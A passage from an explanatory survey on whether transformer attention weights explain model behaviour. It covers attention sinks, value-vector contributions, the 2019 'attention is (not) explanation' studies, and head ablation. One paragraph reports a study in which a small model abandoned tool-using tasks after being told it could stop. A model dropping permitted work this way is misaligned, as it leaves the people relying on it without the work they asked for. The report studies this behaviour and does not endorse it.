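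Ratios can also mislead in the opposite way, by making a small amount of attention look important. A weight that rises from 0.0001 to 0.002 has a lift of 20 but still accounts for only 0.2% of the row, so it helps to report the share of attention as well. Head 0 in layer 18 puts 51% of its attention on tokens that follow a match. Head 29 in layer 22 has a lift of 8.9 for matches of three or more tokens, but puts only 4% of its attention on tokens that follow a match of any length.

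Competition between tokens affects both the difference from the average and the ratio to it. Suppose a head usually gives the previous token a weight of 0.40, but a distant match receives half of the row's attention. The previous token's weight falls to 0.20, giving a difference of −0.20 and a ratio of 0.5, although its logit has not changed. The ratio of two weights in the same row avoids this problem because the softmax normalizer Zᵢ cancels.

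Another option is to separate the positional and content parts of the logits before the softmax. *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2021) did this for ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT that adds position vectors to word vectors at the input. It replaced every word vector with the average word vector, which left only the positional part of the logits. A clean split is harder with RoPE, because content changes the amplitudes and phases of the cosines that depend on the offset.

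Researchers can also hold position fixed and change the content. *Found in the Middle* (2024) measured how much attention a model gave to a document, then subtracted the attention it gave to a dummy document in the same place. This avoids the row-length problem but still assumes that the effects of position and relevance are additive. In tests with the Vicuna model where the relevant document was in the middle of the prompt, the score for ranking documents by attention rose from 0.36 to 0.74 in one setting and from 0.21 to 0.68 in another.

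Such a correction can help even if it is incomplete. *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking* (2026) tested a similar subtraction by shuffling the documents and comparing the resulting rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Without the subtraction, τ was at most 0.285. The subtraction roughly doubled τ but left it well below 1, so the order of the documents still had a large effect on the rankings.

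A permutation test avoids the choice between differences and ratios. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) defines a positional head as one that keeps the same attention pattern when the input tokens are reordered, and a symbolic head as one whose attention moves with the tokens. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) scored heads on both properties at each RoPE frequency. High frequencies mostly went with positional behaviour and low frequencies with symbolic behaviour, but some heads scored high on both at the highest frequencies. According to the paper's theorem, those heads should be attending evenly, since even attention looks the same whether or not it moves with the tokens.

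## Why a large attention weight can carry little information

Comparing attention weights with a distance baseline can reveal that a head singles out a token, but not how much the head takes from it. A weight is only a multiplier. In the row for position i, a head produces the output

o_i = A[i,1] u_1 + A[i,2] u_2 + ... + A[i,i] u_i

where u_j is the value vector at position j after multiplication by the head's part of the layer's output matrix. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06. A weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.4, which is nearly seven times as long.

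The weighted vectors can also cancel. In this invented example, a head attends to four tokens, and each vector has two components.

| Token | Weight | u | Weighted vector | Length | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | (0.1, 0) | (0.06, 0) | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.2 | (2, 0) | (0.40, 0) | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| C | 0.1 | (−3, 0) | (−0.30, 0) | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| D | 0.1 | (0, 1.2) | (0, 0.12) | 0.12 | 0.36 |
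| Output | | | (0.16, 0.12) | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Token C cancels three quarters of what token B adds, so the output is only half as long as B's weighted vector. If C's vector were (−4, 0), the two would cancel completely, and 30% of the attention would add nothing.

The last column is a measure from Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*:

c_ij = A[i,j] × (u_j · o_i) / |o_i|²

A token's share of the attention output can be measured by how much its weighted value vector contributes in the output's direction. The share is negative if the vector points against the output, and the shares in an attention row sum to 1. Token A receives 60% of the attention but accounts for 24% of the output by this measure and 7% of the summed lengths of the weighted value vectors.

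### Separator tokens in BERT

The best-known early measurements come from *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020). The paper studies BERT, a 2018 model in which tokens can attend in both directions. BERT's input has a separator token after each passage, and many heads give the separators large weights.

Kobayashi's group ran BERT on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and multiplied each attention weight by the length of u, the vector it scales. By this measure, the separthe tokens contributed little. For separators, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so the vectors tended to be shorter where the weights were larger. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. These results support the no-op account of attention sinks.

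Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and its vector length was 0.75, compared with 0.06 between its rarity and its attention weight. If Mistral-7B is similar, the distant function words in Oskin's census may supply less information than their share of attention suggests.

Length is still an incomplete measure. In the four-token example, it would rank token C second without showing that C mostly cancels B.

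### How small the sink's value vector is

Recent decoder models, which predict text from left to right, have small value vectors at their sinks too. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) compared the length of the first token's value vector with that of a typical one in the same head. The median ratio was between 0.05 and 0.30 in five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. *SinkRouter* (2026) also found that the value vector of BOS, the start marker, stayed close to zero across layers.

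If the sink's value vector is a tenth as long as an ordinary token's, a weight of 0.8 on the sink contributes as much as a weight of 0.08 on the ordinary token. That can still be more than any other token contributes, because the remaining 0.2 may be spread over hundreds of tokens. Mudarisov and colleagues checked which token most often had the largest product of weight and value length in each head. It was the first token in about 60% of heads in Llama-3.2-1B and 51% in Gemma-7B. In roughly 70% of Llama-2-7B's heads, it was neither the first token nor the current one. These lengths leave out the effect of the output matrix, which can stretch some vectors more than others.

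Some sinks have longer value vectors than others. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the sinks with longer vectors supplied most of the useful signal for its detector of false model output.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone averaged three measures of the first token's share over all layers, heads and queries, using educational web text.

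| Model | Attention weight | Weight × value length | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.632 | 0.147 | 0.243 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.708 | 0.159 | 0.142 |

Both measures that include values are far below the attention weight. Cunningham and Muça Cirone write that taking direction into account lowers the first token's share further, but in the smaller model it raises that share. The last two columns are not strictly comparable, because only the contributions are normalized across all the heads in a layer. The published figures for the 3-billion-parameter Llama are identical to those for the 8-billion-parameter one, which may be a copying error.

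### A small vector can still matter

The sink's value vector also points slightly away from the others. Mudarisov and colleagues found a median cosine of −0.1 to −0.2 between the first token's value vector and those of other tokens. (The cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 at right angles and −1 in opposite directions.) The median cosine between ordinary tokens' value vectors was about 0.1 in Llama and Mistral, and 0.4 in Gemma. In Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found a cosine of about −0.2 between the sink's value vector and those of other tokens, and about 0.2 between those of ordinary tokens.

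The vectors of ordinary tokens therefore share a direction, so the contributions from many small weights can add up along it. Suppose ordinary vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0.2 with one another, while the sink's vector has length 0.2 and a cosine of −0.2 with each of them. If a head spreads its attention evenly over many ordinary tokens, its output has length 0.45.

If the sink takes 75% of the attention, the ordinary tokens together add only 0.11 along their shared direction, and the sink cancels 0.07 of that. The sink also adds 0.13 at right angles to that direction, so the output's length is 0.14. If the sink takes all the attention, the length rises to 0.20. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, where the output was shortest at a sink weight below 1.

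The example supports only part of their description of the sink as an active suppressor of information. The sink reduces the shared component, but it also adds a constant vector of its own to the output. If the sink vector were exactly zero, the output at 75% would be even shorter, at 0.11.

That constant seems to matter to the model. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose steadily. By contrast, *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) concludes from setting the vector to zero that in heads with an average sink weight above 0.75, the first token's value carries no useful semantic information.

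The difference may be partly due to timing, because the second experiment changed the vector after the model had built its KV cache, when it had probably already processed the prompt with the vector intact. The two conclusions are also partly compatible. A value vector that is the same in every prompt carries no information about the text to later tokens, but later layers may have learned to depend on the constant it adds. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) similarly describes the sink's value as a shared bias, in models that handle several kinds of media.

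### Which measure predicts the damage from removal?

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested their measure on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked tokens by attention weight, by weight times length or by the absolute size of the contribution, then set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero. A good ranking should place highest the tokens whose removal raises perplexity the most. Ranking by contribution predicted the rise in perplexity best, and ranking by raw attention weight predicted it worst.

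These results exclude sinks. When sinks could also be removed, removing the tokens with the most attention broke the models immediately. Sinks ranked lower by contribution, so removing tokens in that order did damage more gradually. Cunningham and Muça Cirone treat this as evidence against attention weights, but by their own criterion, a ranking is better if removing its top tokens does more damage. With sinks included, ranking by attention weight reflected the models' dependence on sinks better than ranking by contribution did.

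Attention weights do carry some information about the contributions of tokens after the first. In Llama-3.1-8B, the weight alone explained 45% of the variation in these contributions. Multiplying it by the relative length of the value vector raised this to 58%, and multiplying it by the cosine with the output instead raised it to 83%. For the first token, the weight explained only 8%. A contribution is defined as the product of all three factors, so these percentages show how the variation divides between them, not whether contributions are the right measure.

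### Attention to a position is not attention to a word

Even a large contribution from position 7 may come from words other than the seventh. Suppose the first layer turns the vector at position 7 into a mixture of 60% word 7 and 40% word 2. If a head in the second layer gives that position a weight of 0.8, it takes roughly 0.48 from word 7 and 0.32 from word 2, but the attention plot shows only one dark cell, in column 7. Real layers are not linear, so these percentages are only approximate.

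Induction heads depend on this mixing, as in the "Anna Berg" example.

In *Telling BERT's Full Story*, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) measured the effect on 1,800 texts of at most 64 tokens each. They used derivatives to find how strongly a small change in each token's vector would affect a head's output, and expressed the results as shares.

For the vectors that enter a head directly, the shares closely matched the attention weights, with a correlation above 0.85 in 90% of heads. Much of this agreement follows from the method, because a change in a token's vector reaches the output multiplied by the attention weight and by matrices that are the same for every token. Apart from its effect on the weights themselves, the change counts equally whether the token's value vector is long or short, so this result does not contradict Kobayashi's.

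The match weakened when Pascual and colleagues traced the shares back to the original words. After four layers, the correlation was below 0.5 in most heads, and in the last four layers the median correlation was below 0.25. Vertical and diagonal patterns faded into broader ones, although nearby words still tended to contribute most. Block patterns, in which tokens attend mainly within their own passage, remained visible up to layer 4.

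Pascual's group attributes the fading of the vertical lines to the context that BERT's separators have collected by the middle layers. A head that attends to a separator therefore draws on words from the whole text. This can be true even if separators contribute little in total, because the shares sum to 1 no matter how small the output is.

The first column of a decoder's attention matrix is an exception, because attention to BOS never becomes indirect attention to another word. Mixing does affect heavy hitters later in the text and slash lines above the first layer. For example, a previous-token head in layer 14 reads whatever the earlier layers have gathered at the previous position.

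### Replacing attention with a constant matrix

A head can also move information about the text when its weights contain none. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced each head's attention matrix with its average over many texts, so that every text received the same weights while the value vectors still changed with the words. They tested BERT and two later models of the same type, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, in versions with 144 and 384 heads. They kept the models frozen and trained a small classifier on their vectors for each of six tasks.

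Replacing all heads lowered scores by an average of 8% relative to the original models. Replacing the half that seemed to depend least on the input usually lowered scores little or not at all. Scores fell more for stronger models than for weaker ones. The table shows scores for the smaller RoBERTa, including a version in which Hassid's group set all attention weights to zero.

| Task | Original | Average matrices | All weights zero |
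|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammaticality | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Recognizing paraphrases | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Classifying sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Inference between sentences | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Labelling parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Results varied widely around the 8% average. For names, constant matrices recovered about 90% of what the model lost without attention, but for inference they recovered only a quarter. Some tasks hardly needed attention. The fall from 0.47 to 0.31 is a relative loss of 34%, although Hassid and colleagues write that no drop exceeded 20%.

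The average matrices mostly preserve lines at fixed positions. About 90% of them had a diagonal pattern, and about 40% put most of their weight on the start token or the separators. A head that always attends to the previous token gives it the same weight in every text, but passes on a different word each time.

The texts were short, and most of the tasks were simple classification. In the MInference experiments on long prompts, keeping the line and block positions fixed reduced key-value retrieval accuracy to almost zero.

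### Following attention through features

Newer attribution methods ask what a head supplies to a particular feature, a direction in the model's vectors that often corresponds to a recognizable property of the text. They replace the feed-forward networks with transcoders, networks trained to give nearly the same output using a small number of active features. *Circuit Insights* (2025) calculates how much token j contributes to a feature through one head as

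A[i,j] × (u_j · f)

where f is the direction that the feature responds to. In the four-token example, a feature with direction (0, 1) receives 0.12 from token D and nothing from the other three, which have 90% of the attention.

Most such methods take the attention weights as given. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for instance, freezes the weights at their values for the prompt before tracing paths between features in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. This can show what information a head moved but not why it attended where it did.

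*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) presents a method that also explains the attention weights. A query and a key are each computed from a vector that is approximately a sum of features, so their dot product splits into terms for pairs of features. Pairs with large terms draw the head's attention to the key's position.

In an ordinary model, one large attention weight may be only a small part of how information reaches a feature. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) traced the paths between features in GPT-2. In one comparison, it took more than 40 heads to account for 80% of the attribution, but only five after further training made attention sparse. Over ten examples, the sparse model needed about a sixteenth as many query-key pairs to account for 90% of the attribution. The extra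 training changed the model, so these five heads may not be the most important ones in the original.

### Measures based on output also need a reference point

Even when the value vectors are included, which token matters most depends on what is measured. In the example, token D supplies 36% of the output but all of the input to one feature. A measure also needs a baseline to replace each vector with, such as zero or the vector from another prompt.

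In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) look for the parts of a model that must keep their values to preserve its answer when the other parts take theirs from a second prompt. By this standard, BOS's value vector has no importance, because it is the same in both prompts and so swapping it changes nothing. But setting the vector to zero raised perplexity in Llama-3.1-8B, which shows that the model depends on it even though it carries no information that differs between the prompts.

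Arora and colleagues compared how several methods ranked attention heads and feed-forward blocks in four models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B. Weaker gradient-based methods disagreed with their own method mainly about the feed-forward blocks and much less about the attention heads. These rankings treat each head as a unit, so two methods could agree that a head matters but disagree about which of its attention weights matter.

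## Testing attention as explanation by changing the model

A researcher can test whether an attention weight matters by changing it and checking whether the output changes. Three papers did this with text classifiers in 2019 and disagreed about what the results meant.

Most of those classifiers used a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and produces a vector for each word that also reflects the words around it. An attention layer then gave each vector a weight and took the weighted average, from which a final layer chose a class. In the simplest design, each text had a single row of attention weights, whereas a long-context language model has a matrix of them for every head.

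### Different weights with the same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. In their best-known example, a classifier put a large weight on "waste" in a negative film review and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. They found other weights that emphasized "was" and left the probability at 0.01.

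They looked for such alternatives in two ways, keeping the words' vectors fixed in both. First, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and took the median change in the prediction. It was often small, even in texts where one word had received much of the attention. Then they used an optimizer to search for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions that put no weight on the same words. For many texts, the optimizer found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to that maximum.

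A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let s_t be the score that the final layer would give the vector of word t on its own. The classifier's score for the text is then

α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + ... + α_T s_T

where the weights α sum to 1. Suppose the recurrent network has spread the negative sentiment through the whole review, so that every s_t lies between −5.0 and −4.2. The text's score has to lie in the same range. Whatever the weights are, the predicted probability stays between 0.7% and 1.5%.

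The comparison with other importance measures fits this account. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed, ranked words by how strongly a small change in each would affect the prediction, and compared that ranking with the ranking by attention. The rankings agreed much better for simple classifiers that processed each word separately than for recurrent classifiers, whose vectors had already mixed information from different words. For the simple classifiers, the average Kendall's τ was about 0.65 both on film reviews and on messages about hockey or baseball. For the recurrent classifiers, it was 0.37 on the reviews and about 0.1 on the messages.

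Some predictions did depend on particular attention weights. In a task to recognize diabetes from hospital records, shuffling the weights substantially changed the output for patients with the disease. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in those records reveal the diagnosis. They also caution that importance measures based on small changes are not a ground truth, and that a text may have several valid explanations.

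### Removing the most attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed attention weights instead of rearranging them. Their main classifiers applied attention twice, first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. They set the highest sentence weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to 1. Without rescaling, the vector representing the text would have shrunk in a way that never happened in training.

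In their recurrent classifiers, removing the most attended sentence usually changed the output more than removing a random one, but the predicted class seldom changed. On four datasets with five or ten classes, neither removal changed the class in 84% to 90% of texts. In another 8% to 12%, the class changed only when the most attended sentence was removed.

Serrano and Smith then removed items in ranked order until the class changed. The better a ranking reflects importance, the fewer removals this should take. Ranking by attention took fewer removals than a random order but more than ranking by gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in each weight would affect the decision. In every model whose vectors included context, texts where the gradient ranking took fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1.

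These results are harder to attribute to mixing, because Serrano and Smith removed the vectors that the attention layer received and did not try to trace importance back to the original words. Mixing still made a difference. In models that gave each word a vector without context, the predicted class changed after far fewer removals, and attention ranked the words about as well as gradients or better.

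The test does not transfer easily to a language model. Serrano and Smith point out that when a model chooses among many thousands of possible next words, almost any change might alter the choice. They also tested only the final attention layer, and none of their models had multiple heads.

### What an alternative set of weights proves

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations that Jain and Wallace had found but rejected their argument from alternative weights. A trained part of the classifier computes the weights, and the rest of the classifier learns to work with them. Jain and Wallace had inserted new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one explanation without being the only one.

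Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the classifiers needed learned attention by training versions that gave every word the same weight. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset and from 0.942 to 0.934 on another. Because the learned weights matter so little on these datasets, shuffling them is bound to have little effect. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention can't explain a model's predictions if the model doesn't need it.

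Next, they trained the same classifier with eight other random seeds to see how much the attention weights vary with the seed alone. The weights varied surprisingly little on short film reviews. They varied a lot for patients without diabetes, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for that group are less remarkable.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained whole models to make nearly the same predictions as the original while attending differently. Such models exist, but their attention weights were less extreme than those inserted separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the original and alternative weights to a simple classifier that processed each word without its context.

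| Task | Even weights | Original model's weights | Alternative model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Long film reviews (IMDb) | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On three of the four tasks, the original weights were clearly more useful to the simple classifier than the alternatives. On film reviews, the classifier did worse with the alternatives than with no guidance. For anaemia, though, two different sets of weights were equally useful, which is the situation Jain and Wallace described.

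This is good evidence that learned attention weights are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence about why the original model made its predictions. The weights can help the simple classifier even if the original model relied on something else. They may also carry some of the context that the simple classifier lacked, because the network that computed them had processed the whole text.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

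Part of the dispute comes from two meanings of "explanation". *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. Highlighting "waste" in a bad review is a plausible explanation of a classifier's output, but whether it is faithful depends on how the classifier used the word. The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because people could rely on it in decisions with legal consequences.

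Researchers can measure plausibility by comparing attention with the words that people marked as important. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) did this mainly for recurrent models, after preliminary tests on models like BERT suggested that a single head or layer with plausible attention was unlikely to be found. Even a perfect match with human markings would not show that attention is faithful, since a model may reach the same answer as people in a different way.

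Faithfulness has no direct measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes it as an open problem, because researchers rely on substitute tests with different assumptions, and the conclusions can change with the task and the model. In the 2019 tests, for example, Jain and Wallace examined whether different attention weights could give the same prediction, Wiegreffe and Pinter examined whether the weights identified useful words, and Serrano and Smith examined whether removing highly weighted items changed the decision. Serrano and Smith's test comes closest to measuring faithfulness, and attention did only moderately well on it.

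### Raising the attention on function words

Dangal and Shakya brought the question to language models that predict the next token. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks collect information from nearby words and relay it to later ones. If so, more attention to these tokens might help a model use its context. They therefore added a constant δ to the logit of every function token:

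A′[i,j] = softmax(logit[i,j] + δ) if token j is a function token

with all other logits unchanged. They used the same δ in every head and layer, with values of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2.

Adding δ to a token's attention score multiplies its unnormalized weight by e^δ, which is 7.39 at δ = 2. Softmax then rescales the row. If function tokens had a share p of the row before δ = 2 was added to their scores, each of their weights becomes 7.39/(1 + 6.39p) times as large, or about 2.5 times for p = 0.3.

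Dangal and Shakya report a much smaller increase of 16% to 24%, measured five tokens back with δ = 2. The average weight rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. In a single row, an increase this small would mean that function tokens already held about 80% of the attention. The averages more likely include other words, because OPT's starting value of 0.0113 is also its average for all tokens at distance 5 in their baseline experiment. If the averages do cover all tokens, the function tokens gained more than the reported 16% to 24%.

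The table shows the largest effects in percentage points, with positive numbers for improvement.

| Model | Random seeds | Result | Largest gain | Largest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant gain | 0.33 | not given |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Mixed | 2.82 at distance 15 | −1.53 at distance 40 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant gain | not given | not given |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Harmful | not given | −5.03 at distance 10 |

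OPT improved by an average of 1.6 points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got worse by 0.3 points at distances of 40 to 90. The harm in the larger LLaMA model is doubtful. Its biggest drop came with the weakest bias, δ = 0.1, which can raise a token's weight by at most 10.5%. It would be strange for so small a change to do the most damage, and with two seeds the drop could easily be noise.

It is also unclear what these percentage points measure. Dangal and Shakya describe the effects as changes in behaviour and report them as points of "degradation", but their only formula for degradation describes how attention falls with distance. If they used that formula here, the experiment shows how the bias redistributed attention and is weak evidence about the models' predictions.

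The experiment has other limits even if its outcome was a prediction measure. All texts had at most 512 tokens, so it does not cover long contexts. The bias was applied to every head, including those that must attend elsewhere, such as previous-token heads, and the harm to these heads could cancel a benefit in a few others. Dangal and Shakya acknowledge that they confirmed the shift only at distance 5. At longer distances, the attention sink may have absorbed much of the bias.

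### Changing the function words themselves

Editing the text had clearer effects in some models. Dangal and Shakya replaced all prepositions within a certain distance before a target word with line breaks and measured how much the probability of that word fell. In OPT, it fell by 0.064 when they replaced prepositions within 5 tokens of the target and by 0.095 when they replaced those within 60. Replacing prepositions lowered the probability more than replacing the same number of random content words at 16 of 21 distances in OPT, but at only 7 of 20 in GPT-2 and none in LLaMA-3.2-1B. Line breaks are an awkward replacement because they can become attention sinks themselves.

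In another test, they inserted commas between neighbouring content words. At distance 80, this lowered the target word's probability by 0.007 in GPT-2, while inserting random content words as a control lowered it by 0.029. However, they inserted the control words at random positions, and a stray noun probably disrupts a sentence more than a stray comma does.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words matter because of what the model computes at their positions, not because of how much attention they receive. This can be only partly right, because what the model computes at one position can affect later positions only if they attend to it. At most, their results suggest that the trained models already gave these tokens about as much attention as was useful.

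### Does the decay of attention predict retrieval?

Dangal and Shakya also tested whether models whose attention falls quickly with distance are worse at retrieving facts. Each prompt contained four sentences about people with invented names, separated by filler text. The model had to rank the right name above the other three. Random ranking would succeed in 25% of trials.

| Model | Fall in average attention, distance 5 to 80 | Success at distance 10 | Success at distance 80 |
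|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.7% | 35.5% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 36.0% | 84.0% |

They conclude that decay does not predict retrieval, and they describe OPT's lead over LLaMA as the opposite of what decay would predict. But in their results, attention falls least in OPT, which retrieves best, and most in GPT-2, which retrieves worst, as decay would predict. The three models also differ in size, training and position encoding, so these results cannot establish a link between decay and retrieval, but they do not count against one.

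A better argument for their conclusion is that LLaMA and OPT both succeeded more often at distance 80 than at distance 10, although average attention is much lower at distance 80. This argument is still uncertain, because the facts were also farther apart in the longer prompts, which may have made the wrong names less distracting.

Santana and Vico (2026), in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, found a clearer mismatch between attention and behaviour. They gave Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, tasks that required a broken tool. After the model failed repeatedly, they inserted a message saying that it was not at fault and could stop if it wanted. In another condition, they inserted the same words in random order.

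The scrambled message received an average attention weight of 0.55, compared with 0.43 for the readable one. Yet the model abandoned 18 of 50 tasks after the readable message and only 4 of 50 after the scrambled one, the same number as with no message. Santana and Vico think the scrambled text drew more attention because it was surprising. They did not change the attention weights. They also averaged over the heads of a single layer, so an individual head may have tracked the behaviour more closely.

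### Disabling induction heads and retrieval heads

Disabling whole heads has produced clearer positive results. Induction heads are the most studied case, because their attention pattern suggests that they support in-context learning, the ability to predict better by using earlier parts of the prompt.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that disabling induction heads removed almost all in-context learning from small transformers without feed-forward networks. The result is fairly easy to interpret because in-context learning in these models has to be a sum of the heads' contributions. In models with feed-forward networks, those networks can interact with the heads, and the paper describes its evidence for such models as only suggestive.

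Later experiments added a control that disabled the same number of other heads instead. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) used artificial token sequences that a model could predict only by learning their structure from the prompt. With their induction heads disabled, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted no better than chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. Disabling randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect.

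The control matters because disabling any part of a network may do general damage. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) used it when disabling 1% or 3% of the heads in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Bajaj and colleagues excluded the 300 heads with the highest induction scores from their random heads. A stricter control would also use random heads whose outputs are similar in size to those of the targeted heads, since a randomly chosen head may add very little.

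An attention map cannot replace these experiments. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) disabled heads by setting their outputs to zero while leaving their queries, keys and softmax unchanged. In the first layer with disabled heads, a disabled head has exactly the same attention matrix as a working one, so the line still appears in the plot even though the rest of the model receives nothing from the head.

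In 2024, Wu and colleagues used the same approach to study retrieval heads, which attend to a fact in a long text while the model copies it into its answer. When they masked these heads, models that could previously find the fact often failed or made up an answer. Masking the same number of random heads did much less harm. This experiment is the most directly relevant one here to long-context models because it links a small set of heads to finding information far back in the text.

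### The answer depends on the task

The effect of disabling a head can depend on what is measured. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. When the prompt contained a few solved examples, disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than disabling induction heads did, especially in larger models.

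Some heads are both induction heads and function-vector heads. When the top 2% of function-vector heads were kept intact, disabling the remaining induction heads in models above 1 billion parameters did about as little harm as disabling random heads. Much of the apparent importance of induction heads on this task therefore came from heads that were also function-vector heads.

This does not make the earlier results wrong. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) also found that function-vector heads mattered more for learning from a few examples. But disabling induction heads did more than disabling function-vector heads to reduce the improvement in predictions between early and late tokens. Disabling induction heads also hurt predictions more the later a token came in the text. This makes sense for heads that look for earlier occurrences, since a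 longer text contains more of them.

### Blocking one connection

Disabling a whole head does not show which of its attention weights mattered. In 2023, Geva and colleagues used a more precise method called attention knockout. They set chosen attention logits to minus infinity in several neighbouring layers, so that one position could no longer attend to another, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell.

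One knockout experiment used prompts that ask for a fact, such as the owner of a company. Blocking attention from the last position to the company's name in the later layers made the right answer much less likely. This shows that the model relies on this connection in those layers, or at least that nothing else fully replaces it, whereas an attention map could show only that the last token attends to the name.

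Knockout could also test a single line in an attention matrix. A researcher could test a previous-token head by blocking only offset 1 in that head, then blocking only another offset with a similar total weight. They could test a heavy hitter by blocking its column for later queries while keeping its vector in place. This would be more precise than eviction, which hides the token from every later query in the affected head.

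Blocking a logit before softmax changes the other attention weights in the row, as eviction does. Setting the weight to zero after softmax avoids this but makes the output smaller. Both methods affect more than the connection being tested, and the side effects are largest for attention sinks.

### How removing a head can mislead

A head can look unimportant when researchers disable it because another head takes over its role. In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research found such backup heads in GPT-2 small. They studied sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where certain late heads copy the name "Mary". When the researchers disabled those heads, others that had contributed little began to copy the name.

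Suppose head X adds 2.0 to the logit of the right answer, and head Y adds nothing while X is active but 1.7 when X is disabled. Disabling X alone lowers the logit by only 0.3, disabling Y alone has no effect, and disabling both lowers it by 2.0. Testing heads one at a time would therefore miss most of what X normally does and all of what Y can do.

Ordinary redundancy has a similar effect even if no head changes its behaviour, as happened with the fact planted in several KV groups. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, note more generally that a component's importance can depend on which others are present. A head may be unnecessary in the complete model but essential once the heads that back it up are removed.

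The opposite error comes from unnatural activations. If a head's output in one component is always close to 5, whatever the text is, later layers learn to depend on that value. Setting the head's output to zero moves the component to a value that never occurred in training, and predictions may get much worse even though the head carried no information about the text.

Mean ablation reduces this problem by replacing the head's output with its average over many texts. In the example, the component would stay close to 5 and the predictions would hardly change. Comparing the two methods can separate a head's constant contribution from the information it passes on about a particular text. If the head normally switches between two very different outputs, the average lies between them and can still be unnatural.

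Researchers can lower the risk of both errors by disabling heads both individually and in groups, comparing several replacements, and checking that the model still does well on unrelated tasks. If a model without its retrieval heads can't find a fact but still writes fluent text, general damage is unlikely to explain the failure.

### Which test supports which claim

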